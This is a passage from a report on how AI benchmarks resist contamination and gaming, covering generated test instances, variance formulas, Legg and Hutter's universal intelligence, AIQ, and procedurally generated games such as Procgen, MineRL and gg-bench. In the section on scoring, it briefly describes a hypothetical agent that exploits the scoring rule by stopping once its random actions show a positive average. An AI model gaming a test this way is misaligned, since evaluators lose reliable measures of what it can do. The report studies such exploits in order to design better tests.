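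Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined the whole dataset and found that its numbers were indeed larger than those in the original questions. They also reran 20 of the open models. Because instances of one template are not independent, they resampled whole templates with replacement 2,000 times and recalculated the difference between old and new questions each time.

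The difference was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. For four of these, it stopped being significant once Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers. For another model, phi-2, the disadvantage disappeared when they asked it to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, which suggests that arithmetic was its main problem. For two others, they found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

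The other 12 models may also have been affected. Each template has only one original question, so the baseline is noisy. For Gemma2-9b-it, scores varied between sets with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the comparison would often miss a real loss of 3 or 4 points. But 8 of the 20 results were significant, when chance alone would be expected to produce about one. Some small models of 2024 probably did depend on having seen the GSM8K questions or very similar ones. The evidence for a general inability to reason is much weaker. All the models in the re-analysis had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it has little bearing on the leading models of 2026.

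### Rewording a question

An easier defence is to keep the numbers and logic of a test question and rewrite the text around them. The GSM-Symbolic results suggest that small changes of this kind, such as new names, have very little effect on scores, even for models that lose several points when the numbers change. ICLR Blogposts reports a similar finding from UniCode, a generator of programming problems. Language models did equally well on two problems with the same logic, one about a card game and the other about scheduling in an operating system.

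A model that can solve a problem should score equally well on the original and a version with a different story, but equal scores could also mean that rewriting has failed to neutralise a leak. In the MuSR experiment, training on reworded questions raised scores on the originals, so training on the originals could plausibly raise scores on the rewrites. New numbers at least change the answer, so a model can't succeed by repeating one it has memorised.

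### Testing the same rule again

If a model solves one instance, how likely is it to solve the next? Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, looked at this with the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, using ARC-GEN to make new grids. They wanted to know whether a model that finds a puzzle's rule can also use it in other ways. For each puzzle, the model has to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
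- decide which of five pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new example of it
- repair a pair of grids that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

A model passes a puzzle only if it succeeds at all five. GPT-5.4 produced the correct output grid for 84.2% of the 400 puzzles but passed only 46.6%.

The researchers then took 50 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed and removed those with very simple rules, which left 20. They tested GPT-5.4 on ten new configurations of each. Most of the grids and corrupted pairs were new. GPT-5.4 failed at least one of the ten configurations on 15 of the 20 puzzles, and its average success rate was 70%.

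Passing every configuration is a demanding standard, so this result is less bad than it sounds. A model with a 90% chance of passing each configuration has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

The choice of puzzles also guarantees some decline. Suppose GPT-5.4 had a 70% chance of passing each of these puzzles, whatever grids it received. Its starting score would be 100%, because it had just passed every puzzle chosen, and its retest score would fall to 70% even if the new grids were no harder. Something like this clearly happened in the main experiment. GPT-5.4 passed 185 of the 400 puzzles in one full run but only 146 of those 185 in the other, a drop of about a fifth, even though Beger and colleagues used the same seed for both runs and introduced no new instances.

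Beger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of new instances from ordinary randomness in the model's answers, because OpenAI doesn't let users control that randomness for this model. But when they repeated the original configurations of the same 20 puzzles, GPT-5.4 failed 25.5% of the time, compared with 30% on the new ones. The two figures aren't fully comparable, partly because on the new configurations GPT-5.4 did not have to write its program again but did have to invent examples that differed from its earlier ones. Still, they are close enough to suggest that most of the failures had little to do with the change of instance. A cleaner experiment would run several instances of each puzzle several times each, and compare the variation between instances with the variation between runs of the same instance.

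### How much evidence more instances provide

The number of possible instances can be enormous. *BeyondBench*, by Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, generates arithmetic, number-sequence and logic problems from 44 tasks, some with several versions, for 117 variations in total. A program checks every answer. Each task has more than 10^15 possible instances, so a model trained on a billion of them would have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of having seen a randomly drawn test instance.

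The 2025 models still had trouble with the ten hardest tasks, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21% and Llama-3.3-70B 27.16%. Without access to tools, GPT-5's accuracy on the whole benchmark fell by 16.81% and GPT-5-nano's by 43.95%. A model that can run code may be able to write one algorithm for a task and use it on every instance, so scores with and without tools measure rather different abilities.

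Srivastava and colleagues list the size of the problem space as one of three guarantees against contamination, along with checkable answers and the ability to present the same problem in new forms. The size protects strongly against memorised instances, but there are only 44 task families, and both the tasks and the software that generates them are public.

The all-or-nothing families discussed earlier are a special case of a more general formula for the standard error. Suppose a test has F families, drawn at random from a larger space, with m instances of each. Every family has its own true success rate for the system being tested. The *between-family variance* is the variance of those rates. The *within-family variance* measures how much results differ among instances of the same family, and for a family with success rate p it is p(1 − p), averaged over the families. Then

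SE² = (between-family variance)/F + (within-family variance)/(F × m).

If a benchmark has 20 families with 50 instances each, a between-family variance of 0.09 and a within-family variance of 0.16, the standard error of its score is √(0.09/20 + 0.16/1,000) = √(0.0045 + 0.00016), or 6.8 percentage points. Someone who treated all 1,000 questions as independent would calculate √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points, and would be far too confident in the score.

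More instances reduce only the second term, which is already small. With the same two variances, different designs give these results:

| Families | Instances of each | Total questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

The first few instances of each family are useful, but after that a tester gains much more by adding families than by adding instances. However, if the tester cares only about the 20 families in the test, the first term disappears, and 50 instances of each family give an error of 1.3 points.

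The published results for GSM-Symbolic allow a rough estimate of the standard error. Llama3-8b-instruct's average of 74.6% implies a total variance of 0.746 × 0.254 = 0.189. Its standard deviation of 2.9 points between sets of 100 implies a within-family variance of about 0.084, which leaves about 0.105 between families. The model's average over 5,000 questions therefore has a standard error of about 3.3 points as a measure of how it would do on other templates of this kind, compared with 0.6 if all the questions were independent.

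PotARCin contains a more extreme case. For the 20 retested puzzles, the researchers ran GPT-5.4's programs on up to 10,000 additional grids each, and no result changed. Once a program had handled about the first 50 generated grids correctly, further grids of the same kind added almost nothing.

Results were very different when Beger and colleagues tested the models on 50 handmade puzzles with new rules. GPT-5.4's accuracy at producing the correct output grid fell from 84.2% on the public puzzles to 31.0% on these, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 87.6% to 64.0%. Some of this decline is due to difficulty, since the researchers think the new puzzles are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, and some is probably due to the models' earlier training on the public ones. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. But testing the models on new grids for the old puzzles, however many, would not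 have revealed how badly they did on puzzles with new rules.

### Public and secret seeds

Generators can also help testers detect leaks. A tester publishes one set of seeds, along with the tasks they produce, and keeps another set secret. At first both sets are equally new to every model, so scores on them should differ only by chance. If a later model does much better on the public set, it has probably trained on those tasks. Both sets come from the same distribution, so the tester doesn't have to show that they are equally difficult, as was necessary with GSM1k.

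PARAMETR-Bench, a small framework with four multi-step physics tasks for AI agents, uses this design. Its creator released the public seeds with the data and answers they produce, to make a leak as likely as possible. The first results, from May 2026, covered four models and serve only as a baseline. They provide no evidence about contamination, because no models that might have trained on the published material existed yet. The creator plans to repeat the comparison after about a year.

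The framework also generates its grading criteria. In one task, an agent must work out the redshifts of several galaxies, a measure of how far their light has shifted towards longer wavelengths. The correct values differ with every seed, so the designer writes a template for each criterion, with slots for the galaxy's name and the acceptable range. The generator fills these slots from the same hidden values it used to create the data, and a language model marks the agent's answer against the completed criteria. The criteria always match the data, but a bug in the generator can affect both, and the marking would not reveal it.

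Only a large leak would show up. Each set has four instances of each of the four tasks, or 16 in total. Both sets use the same tasks, so differences between families cancel out and only the within-family variance matters. If that is 0.16, as in the earlier example, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.16/16), or about 14 points, and a convincing gap would need to be nearly 30 points. Partial credit probably lowers this somewhat. More seeds would lower it further, so extra instances are what the tester needs here, unlike in a test of general ability. But even with thousands of seeds, the comparison would detect only training on the published tasks, because a developer who practised on the generator itself would raise both scores equally.

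## Drawing tasks from the space of all programs

The generators described so far produce only kinds of task that their designers already understand. A more ambitious approach includes every task that a computer could run, so that nobody has to choose the families. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses this task space to define intelligence, for people, animals and machines, as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

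### Universal intelligence

An *environment* here is anything that repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward and receives an action in reply. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can only choose "up" or "down", and on turn k it receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate. An agent that only tracks which action has yielded the most reward will never discover this, but one that also considers its recent actions will.

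The universal intelligence of an agent is a weighted sum of its results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for the environment. This quantity is its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The length depends on the *reference machine*, which is in effect the programming language.
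- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every additional bit.

Suppose an agent's expected reward is 0.8 in an environment with a 10-bit program and 0.4 in one with a 12-bit program. The first environment adds 0.8/1,024, or about 0.0008, to the agent's score, and the second adds 0.4/4,096, or about 0.0001. The formula is a version of Hernández-Orallo's average-case performance in which program length determines the weights.

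Kolmogorov complexity measures how irregular something is. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long irregular string has no program much shorter than itself. A complex environment can still be very easy, for example if its program is elaborate but always gives the maximum reward.

Specialised programs do badly on this measure. Deep Blue would earn a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and the program would fail in almost all the simpler ones. Legg and Hutter calculate that a crude learner, which keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, would score higher than Deep Blue.

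### No free lunch

Legg and Hutter couldn't give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. Even in a finite task space, equal weights would make the measure useless. Suppose a system sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to predict the third, and all eight sequences are equally likely. A system that always repeats the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, which is half of them. Any other rule also gets four out of eight, because each pair of opening digits is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another.

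The "no free lunch" theorems hold for the same reason. When every possible task is equally likely, past observations contain no information about future ones, so learning from them can't help.

Weighting by program length avoids this problem because it makes regular tasks more common than irregular ones. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. Legg and Hutter point out that a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. They justify preferring 10 by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. The weights are therefore an assumption about what tasks are like, and agents that share this assumption will score better.

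### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Nobody can compute universal intelligence exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires checking that no shorter program does the same thing, but some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition rather than a test, and suggest that testers could estimate it by generating random programs.

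Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test of this kind, which they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They don't have to calculate K. If a generator picks bits at random until a program is complete, any particular program of n bits has a probability of 2^(−n). Short programs therefore come up more often, and a plain average of the results already contains the right kind of weighting:

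AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

where N is the number of programs, pᵢ is the i-th program drawn, and V̂ is the reward that the agent actually earned in it.

The reference language is BF, which has eight one-character instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which writes a random number. The test works as follows:

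1. The generator draws a random program, along with a bit that decides whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards.
2. It deletes instructions that cancel each other out, and discards programs that can't read the agent's actions or can't write any output.
3. The agent and the program interact for a fixed number of turns. On each turn, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward, which the test scales to between −100 and 100, and an observation.
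4. If a program needs more than 1,000 steps on any turn, the tester discards it. About 90% of programs stay within this limit.
5. The tester averages the rewards over all the remaining programs.

A three-instruction program could read the agent's last action and return that number as both the reward and the observation. The agent would do best by always choosing the highest number, or the lowest if the reward's sign is reversed. Because reversed and normal signs are equally likely, an agent that acts at random has an expected AIQ of zero.

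Legg and Veness also made the sampling more efficient. They ran each program with both signs, compared agents on the same programs, and grouped programs by length and the instructions they contained. They then drew more programs from the groups where results varied most, and corrected the average for this. Grouping alone made the test about four times as efficient. It halved the proportion of very short programs in the sample, although their weight in the final score stayed the same.

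They tested six agents, using 10,000 programs for each except the slowest. With 100,000 turns per program, the ranking from worst to best was:

1. an agent that acts at random
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each situation
4. Q(λ), a more general form of Q-learning
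5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI, which builds a model of its environment and plans ahead

Legg and Veness expected this order. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI ranked lower while the others stayed in the same order, probably because its more complex model takes longer to learn. The ranking is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that AIQ measures general intelligence. Three of the six agents are versions of one algorithm, and the researchers tuned the settings of most of the agents to get the best AIQ. Because each test used 10,000 programs, this tuning probably did little to inflate the scores by chance, but it did fit the agents to this distribution of tasks.

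A replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), obtained similar results for Freq and the three forms of Q-learning but different ones for MC-AIXI, the most sophisticated agent, for which Legg and Veness had drawn fewer programs. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), Vadinský judged AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence at the time, despite several known limitations.

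### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo had already used program length to build a test for people. His *C-test* consists of letter sequences of increasing complexity, such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. People's scores correlated highly with their scores on an IQ test. But other researchers then showed that fairly simple specialised programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, which made a high score on letter sequences poor evidence of general intelligence in a machine. The C-test also took a lot of computation to build. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

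*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an interactive successor and raised several objections to simply drawing environments with Legg and Hutter's weights. Very simple environments would dominate the sample. Many would be useless for comparing agents because they would give the same reward whatever the agent did, and some would take far too long to respond. The agent's own speed would also not count.

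Their *anytime test* changes the task space and the procedure to address these problems:

- Every environment has to be *reward-sensitive*, so the agent can always still affect its future rewards.
- Every environment has to be *balanced*. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random should average zero.
- The measure of complexity adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program, which excludes very slow environments and makes the measure computable.
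- The test starts with the simplest environments and very short time slots. When the agent succeeds, the environments become more complex and the slots longer. When it fails, the complexity falls again.

The tester can stop at any point and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The same procedure could in principle suit a fast program, a slow one, a child or an ape.

### People against Q-learning

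In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried a simplified version on Q-learning and on 20 staff and PhD students from a university department. Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine connected cells. Two programmed characters, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards behind them. The subject could see both characters but had to work out which was which and collect as much reward as possible in 20 to 80 moves. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so the display did not reveal which character was Evil.

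Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), explains that the trial was meant to check whether differences in score matched the real differences in intelligence between the systems. They did not match, as people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, with no statistically significant difference. The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference, so people could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.05 ahead to about 0.09 behind. Although the trial was small, its results make a large human advantage on this test unlikely.

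Preparation may explain part of the result. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose Q-learning's two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 practice sessions on random environments, while the people had no practice. But they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test was probably not general enough. Legg and Veness suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

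Insa-Cabrera and colleagues put much of the blame on the universal distribution, Legg and Hutter's weighting by program length, because it makes rich interaction very unlikely. Their trial is limited evidence for this because it tested a much narrower task space than the theory describes. It fixed the number of cells in advance, did not adapt to the subject, and used a generator that could produce only repeating patterns. They wanted future tests to include more environments with social interaction and opportunities to build on earlier knowledge. Their project, anYnt, later proposed the "Darwin-Wallace distribution", which it describes as a more realistic source of environments.

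### Preparing for the commonest environments

Although no developer can prepare for an infinite task space, drawing tasks at random from all possible programs protects a test from gaming only if the generator spreads the draws fairly evenly. Weighting by program length spreads them very unevenly.

One 10-bit program has as much weight as 1,024 programs of 20 bits. In a test with 10,000 random programs, each 10-bit program would appear about ten times on average, while a given 20-bit program would have only about a 1% chance of appearing. A developer could list the shortest programs, work out the best policy for each, and build a system that recognises them from their first few observations. This would be the "big switch" from the start of the report, and keeping the seed secret would not prevent it. Legg and Hutter noticed the related danger that if a tester runs through programs from shortest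 to longest, an agent with a memory could learn the order, so they would reset the agent between environments.

How much a developer could gain this way depends on the short programs' share of the total weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 would have about 95% of it. The estimate is only a rough illustration, because a language may have so many long programs that together they outweigh the short ones. In AIQ, programs of up to ten instructions made up almost 40% of the valid programs generated. Ten BF instructions amount to more than 30 bits, so most of AIQ's weight is on programs much longer than the few in the 95% estimate. There are fewer distinct environments than programs, though, because different programs can behave the same way.

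Environments with short programs can distort a ranking even if they carry only 40% of the weight. If one system averages 60 in those environments and zero in all the others, its overall score is 24, which beats a system that averages 20 everywhere. This isn't gaming under Legg and Hutter's definition, because the specialist has the higher weighted average. But anyone who took the score as evidence about unfamiliar and more complex tasks would choose the wrong system.

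Testers could reduce the problem by selecting tasks by difficulty instead of program length. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find a good policy, including the steps spent trying and checking other policies. A tester could then draw equally from each level of difficulty, so that easy tasks no longer dominated. However, someone would have to estimate the difficulty of each task, which AIQ avoids by running whatever programs it draws.

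Some programs are trivial environments because they ignore the agent's actions, so every agent earns the same reward. Legg and Veness run each program once with its original rewards and once with them negated. The rewards from these trivial programs therefore cancel out and don't inflate anyone's score, but running them still wastes the tester's effort. If 70% of the environments can't distinguish between two agents, a sample of 10,000 is about as informative for comparing them as 3,000 that can. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five instructions uninteresting, while many with 30 seemed incomprehensible to them.

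An agent can also exploit the way a test turns rewards into a score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an agent that acts at random until its average reward is positive and then stops. It would end with a positive score in any balanced environment without having learned anything. They propose counting fewer actions the longer an agent waits. If an agent takes ten actions in the first 6 seconds of a 60-second slot and then stops, only the first 10 × 6/60 = 1 action counts. A lucky streak just before the agent stops soon drops out of the score.

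### Choosing the reference machine

The weights also depend on the language in which the tester measures program length. In a language built around lists, environments that involve lists have shorter programs and therefore larger weights. If a program of c bits can make one machine imitate another, switching to the imitating machine adds at most c bits to any environment's complexity K. But an environment's weight can still fall by a factor of up to 2^c, which is about a million when c = 20.

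On an artificially chosen reference machine, a program that can only play chess would count as highly intelligent. Suppose an ordinary reference machine is modified so that the one-digit program 0 produces the chess environment, while any program that starts with 1 runs as before without that first digit. Chess now has a complexity of 1 and a weight of one half. Since the weights can't add up to more than 1, all the other environments together have at most the other half. If Deep Blue earned nearly all the reward available at chess, it would score at least about half of the highest possible total.

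Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any computable agent, some reference machine gives it a score close to the maximum. They concluded that universal intelligence is a subjective measure.

Supporters reply that testers should use simple, natural machines. Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on BF's tape and reversed the order of rewards and observations, and got qualitatively the same results. But these were small changes to one language, which Legg and Veness describe as a single data point. Bill Hibbard, an early critic, proposed leaving out environments below some minimum complexity, which would make the choice of machine matter less. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that nobody knows where to set the minimum, and that a test without simple environments could not measure weak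 agents.

Publishing the reference machine before developers submit their systems would stop a tester from choosing one that favours a particular agent. It would also let developers learn which environments are most common and prepare for them.

### Universal or human-centred tasks

Chollet rejects the idea of a universal task space. In his view, intelligence always has a scope, and no system can be good at learning everything, as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest. People are good at learning the kinds of task that human life involves. A test that compares machines with people should therefore use tasks within that scope and assume only basic knowledge that nearly all people share, such as how objects behave, counting and simple geometry. He designed the ARC puzzles on this principle.

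Legg and Hutter object that tests designed for people make assumptions that machines can violate. A machine could do well on an IQ test, as machines do at chess, by means that people don't use. For example, it could have separate algorithms for number series, shapes and verbal analogies, and be almost useless at anything else. Legg and Hutter also argue that computation is a more neutral basis for a test than the abilities that people happen to value. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, makes a similar case for testing current AI models with tasks based on the mathematics of randomness and prediction, instead of human questions with expected answers.

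The no-free-lunch theorems don't settle this dispute, because they rule out a test that weights all tasks equally, which Legg and Hutter never proposed. The pair's objection to IQ tests doesn't settle it either, because Chollet shares their worry about specialised programs and tries to address it with puzzles that developers have not seen.

The harder problem for the universalists is checking that their measure works. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that people might not have much more universal intelligence than some machine-learning algorithms, so they could have treated a tie between people and Q-learning as a discovery. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the tie as a sign that the test was faulty. This was reasonable, but it meant judging a supposedly universal test by whether it agreed with ordinary human judgements about who is more intelligent.

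Chollet's approach seems better supported for a benchmark meant to predict how AI systems will do on work people care about, because results on random BF programs have no established connection with such work. Legg and Veness partly concede the point by suggesting that any complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is about as common in the test as in reality. But someone would have to decide what to include in that machine and how common to make it, which would bring back the human choices that the universal task space was supposed to remove.

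## Testing on unseen game levels and unseen games

Games are far more varied than narrow templates such as arithmetic stories, and people can usually learn them, which isn't true of random BF programs. Each game is a task family and each level is an instance, so a tester can present new levels of a game the developers know, or a game they have never seen.

### Evaluation overfitting

Much of the early work concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers commonly tested a learning algorithm in the same simulated environment they had used to develop it. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) argue in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that the score may then reflect the designers' knowledge of the environment instead of the algorithm's ability to learn. Their example is Mountain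 Car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must build up speed to leave a valley. In this task, an agent that starts with the best policy already stored will beat every agent that has to learn one.

Whiteson and colleagues call the general problem *evaluation overfitting*, in which an algorithm does well in the test but not across the *target distribution*, the range of conditions that the test should represent. Fitting an algorithm to the target distribution itself is harmless. Simulators make overfitting easy because they supply unlimited data, so designers can keep adjusting an algorithm until it suits one environment. Whiteson and colleagues think most overfitting is unintentional, but they still want tests that a selfish designer couldn't exploit, so that honest researchers don't have to worry about their own biases.

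Their remedy is to test each agent in many environments drawn from a distribution. A *generalised environment* is a pair G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. In one helicopter contest, for example, every trial had a different wind and the agent did not know its speed, so designers could not build in the right response and the agent had to adapt in flight.

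Whiteson and colleagues describe three ways to run such a test:

- In the *open* version, designers can draw as many practice environments from G as they like, and the evaluator then draws new ones for the test.
- In the *secret* version, designers don't know G and receive only a fixed set of practice environments.
- In the *meta-generalised* version, the evaluator first draws a distribution at random and then draws a series of environments from it, and repeats this many times. Each distribution could represent the winds of a different region.

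The open version lets researchers compare algorithms developed years apart, but designers can specialise in G itself. If the winds in G differ from real winds, an agent can excel in the test and crash outdoors. This is *generator overfitting*, which Whiteson and colleagues call "uncertainty overfitting". The secret version protects against it but needs a trusted third party, and G has to stay secret for as long as the comparisons continue. Whiteson and colleagues think this version is probably practical only for one-off events such as competitions. The meta-generalised version needs no secrecy but may need too many trials.

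They demonstrated the idea with an algorithm that divides the range of each measurement, such as the car's position, into tiles and learns a value for each tile. The usual form needs to know the range in advance. They compared a version that worked out the range as it went along, one given a range wide enough for every environment, and one given the correct range for each environment. They created the environments by varying three standard benchmarks, adding noise and transforming the measurements. They then tried 3,024 configurations of each version on 25 environments and tested the best on 100 others.

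The adaptive version did significantly better than the one with the wide range and about as well as the one given the correct range. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environments to favour adaptation, so the result is not a reason to prefer the algorithm. But in a test with a single environment, the designers could have found the right range by experiment, and the ability to adapt would have shown no benefit.

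Testing in many environments also makes scores harder to combine. If one game awards thousands of points and another awards ten, a plain average mostly reflects the first. Whiteson and colleagues suggest counting how often one agent beats another in the same environment. When they pooled their three benchmarks, the configuration with the highest average score was significantly worse than another by this measure.

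### New levels of known games

CoinRun is a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A generator turns each of about four billion seeds into a level. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, with the same total amount of practice, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. They also trained agents on an unlimited supply of levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with two sizes of neural network.

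| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels mastered them almost perfectly but failed a third of new ones. As the number of training levels grew, memorising them became less useful, and the gap between performance on training and new levels closed. In mazes, closing the gap took many more levels. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of them and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 training mazes.

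An agent that scores as well on unseen levels as on its training levels has learned to handle what the level generator produces, but this skill may be narrower than it seems. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that ignores the coin, runs right and avoids obstacles will score as well as one that looks for it. Testing on new levels from the same generator can't distinguish the two. Cobbe and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generators had supplied their training levels.

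*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, several games inspired by Atari classics and a maze game. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on unseen levels as on the ones they had trained on.

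Another of their experiments shows that a fixed test can badly overstate what agents have learned. Agents played each game's levels in a fixed order and restarted from the first level after any failure, roughly as in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games that had long been the standard benchmark. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers randomised the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

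Procgen handles the problem of different scoring scales by converting each reward R to

(R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min),

where R_min is roughly what an agent can earn without seeing the screen and R_max is roughly the highest achievable reward. At the hard setting, these limits are 4 and 10 in the maze game and 0 and 40 in BigFish, a game about eating smaller fish. A reward of 7 therefore counts as 0.5 in the maze game but only 0.175 in BigFish.

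The agents in these experiments were small by current standards, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest. The design also tests only new levels, because each agent trains and plays on a single game. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition that went further by evaluating entries on four additional games, which the organisers had created and withheld.

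### Retraining agents in an altered Minecraft

In most competitions, entrants submit a finished agent. The organisers can test it on new levels, but they can't easily tell how much of its skill was learned and how much came from its designers. In the MineRL competitions, the organisers dealt with this by training the final agents themselves. *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* (Houghton, Milani and colleagues, 2020) describes this as evaluating learning procedures instead of trained agents.

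The task was to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in randomly generated worlds. Getting a diamond takes many steps. A player needs wood to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron for an iron pickaxe, which can finally mine the diamond. The 2020 competition had two rounds:

1. Teams developed a learning procedure and used it to train an agent. They could use 60 million frames of recorded human play, 8 million frames of practice and four days on one graphics processor. The organisers tested these agents in worlds built from withheld seeds.
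2. Teams submitted only their training code. The organisers ran it from scratch, within the same limits, in a version of the game with different textures, different effects of actions and altered dynamics.

A similar second round in 2019 did not keep out hand-built knowledge. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* that teams still split the task into small policies that relied on knowing what the items and actions were. In 2020 the organisers therefore disguised this information by using a neural network to convert the agent's inventory and available actions into lists of 64 numbers between −1 and 1. A designer could no longer write a rule such as "make a pickaxe when there is enough wood", because nothing in the lists identified the wood or the pickaxe. The rules also banned hand-made rewards for finding particular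 objects.

Agents earned points for each milestone, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for a diamond. The winning team averaged 72.5 out of a possible 1,571 in the second round, slightly more than an agent would get if the stone pickaxe were its last milestone. The same team had come fifth in the first round with 6.4. It probably improved its code between rounds, so the increase doesn't measure how retraining affects scores.

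With retraining, unlike with new levels alone, a team can't use a policy it trained for months on expensive hardware or store the solution in the agent. But teams still knew that the game was Minecraft, so they could choose a learning procedure that suited it and try many variations on the public version.

The method also takes a lot of computing power. Houghton and colleagues report that the 2019 organisers retrained only the ten best teams' entries, with up to five attempts each. This was feasible because each run used a single processor for a few days. Independent testers could not retrain a leading language model in the same way.

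### Games written by a language model

General Game Playing, a competition format from 2005, tests programs on unfamiliar games. The programs have to play several games without being engineered for any particular one, and they receive each game's rules in a formal language shortly before play. The format rewards general methods, but someone has to keep supplying unfamiliar games.

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) give this job to a language model. Their reasoning is that a model can write a game that it can't play well, so testers can replace the games whenever they leak, and stronger models may write harder ones. The benchmark, gg-bench, consists of two-player games that OpenAI's o1 created for about $1,160. The process works as follows:

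1. The model writes 1,000 rulebooks for turn-based strategy games that work as text.
2. It writes a program for each game, including a function that lists the legal moves, and a description of what each move means.
3. Automatic filters remove games with too many possible actions, programs that crash, and games that take more than 100 moves or an hour and a half.
4. For each remaining game, an agent learns by playing against earlier versions of itself for a million steps. The researchers save four versions from different stages of training.
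5. They compare these versions with one another. If no version beats another more than 80% of the time, they discard the game. Otherwise, the losing version in the most one-sided pairing becomes the opponent for the language models.

Only 126 of the 1,000 games were left. The last step is meant to ensure that every opponent can be beaten, and on average the stronger agents won 91% of their games against the chosen opponents. This figure may be somewhat too high, because picking the most one-sided of several pairings favours lucky results, as does picking the best of 20 versions.

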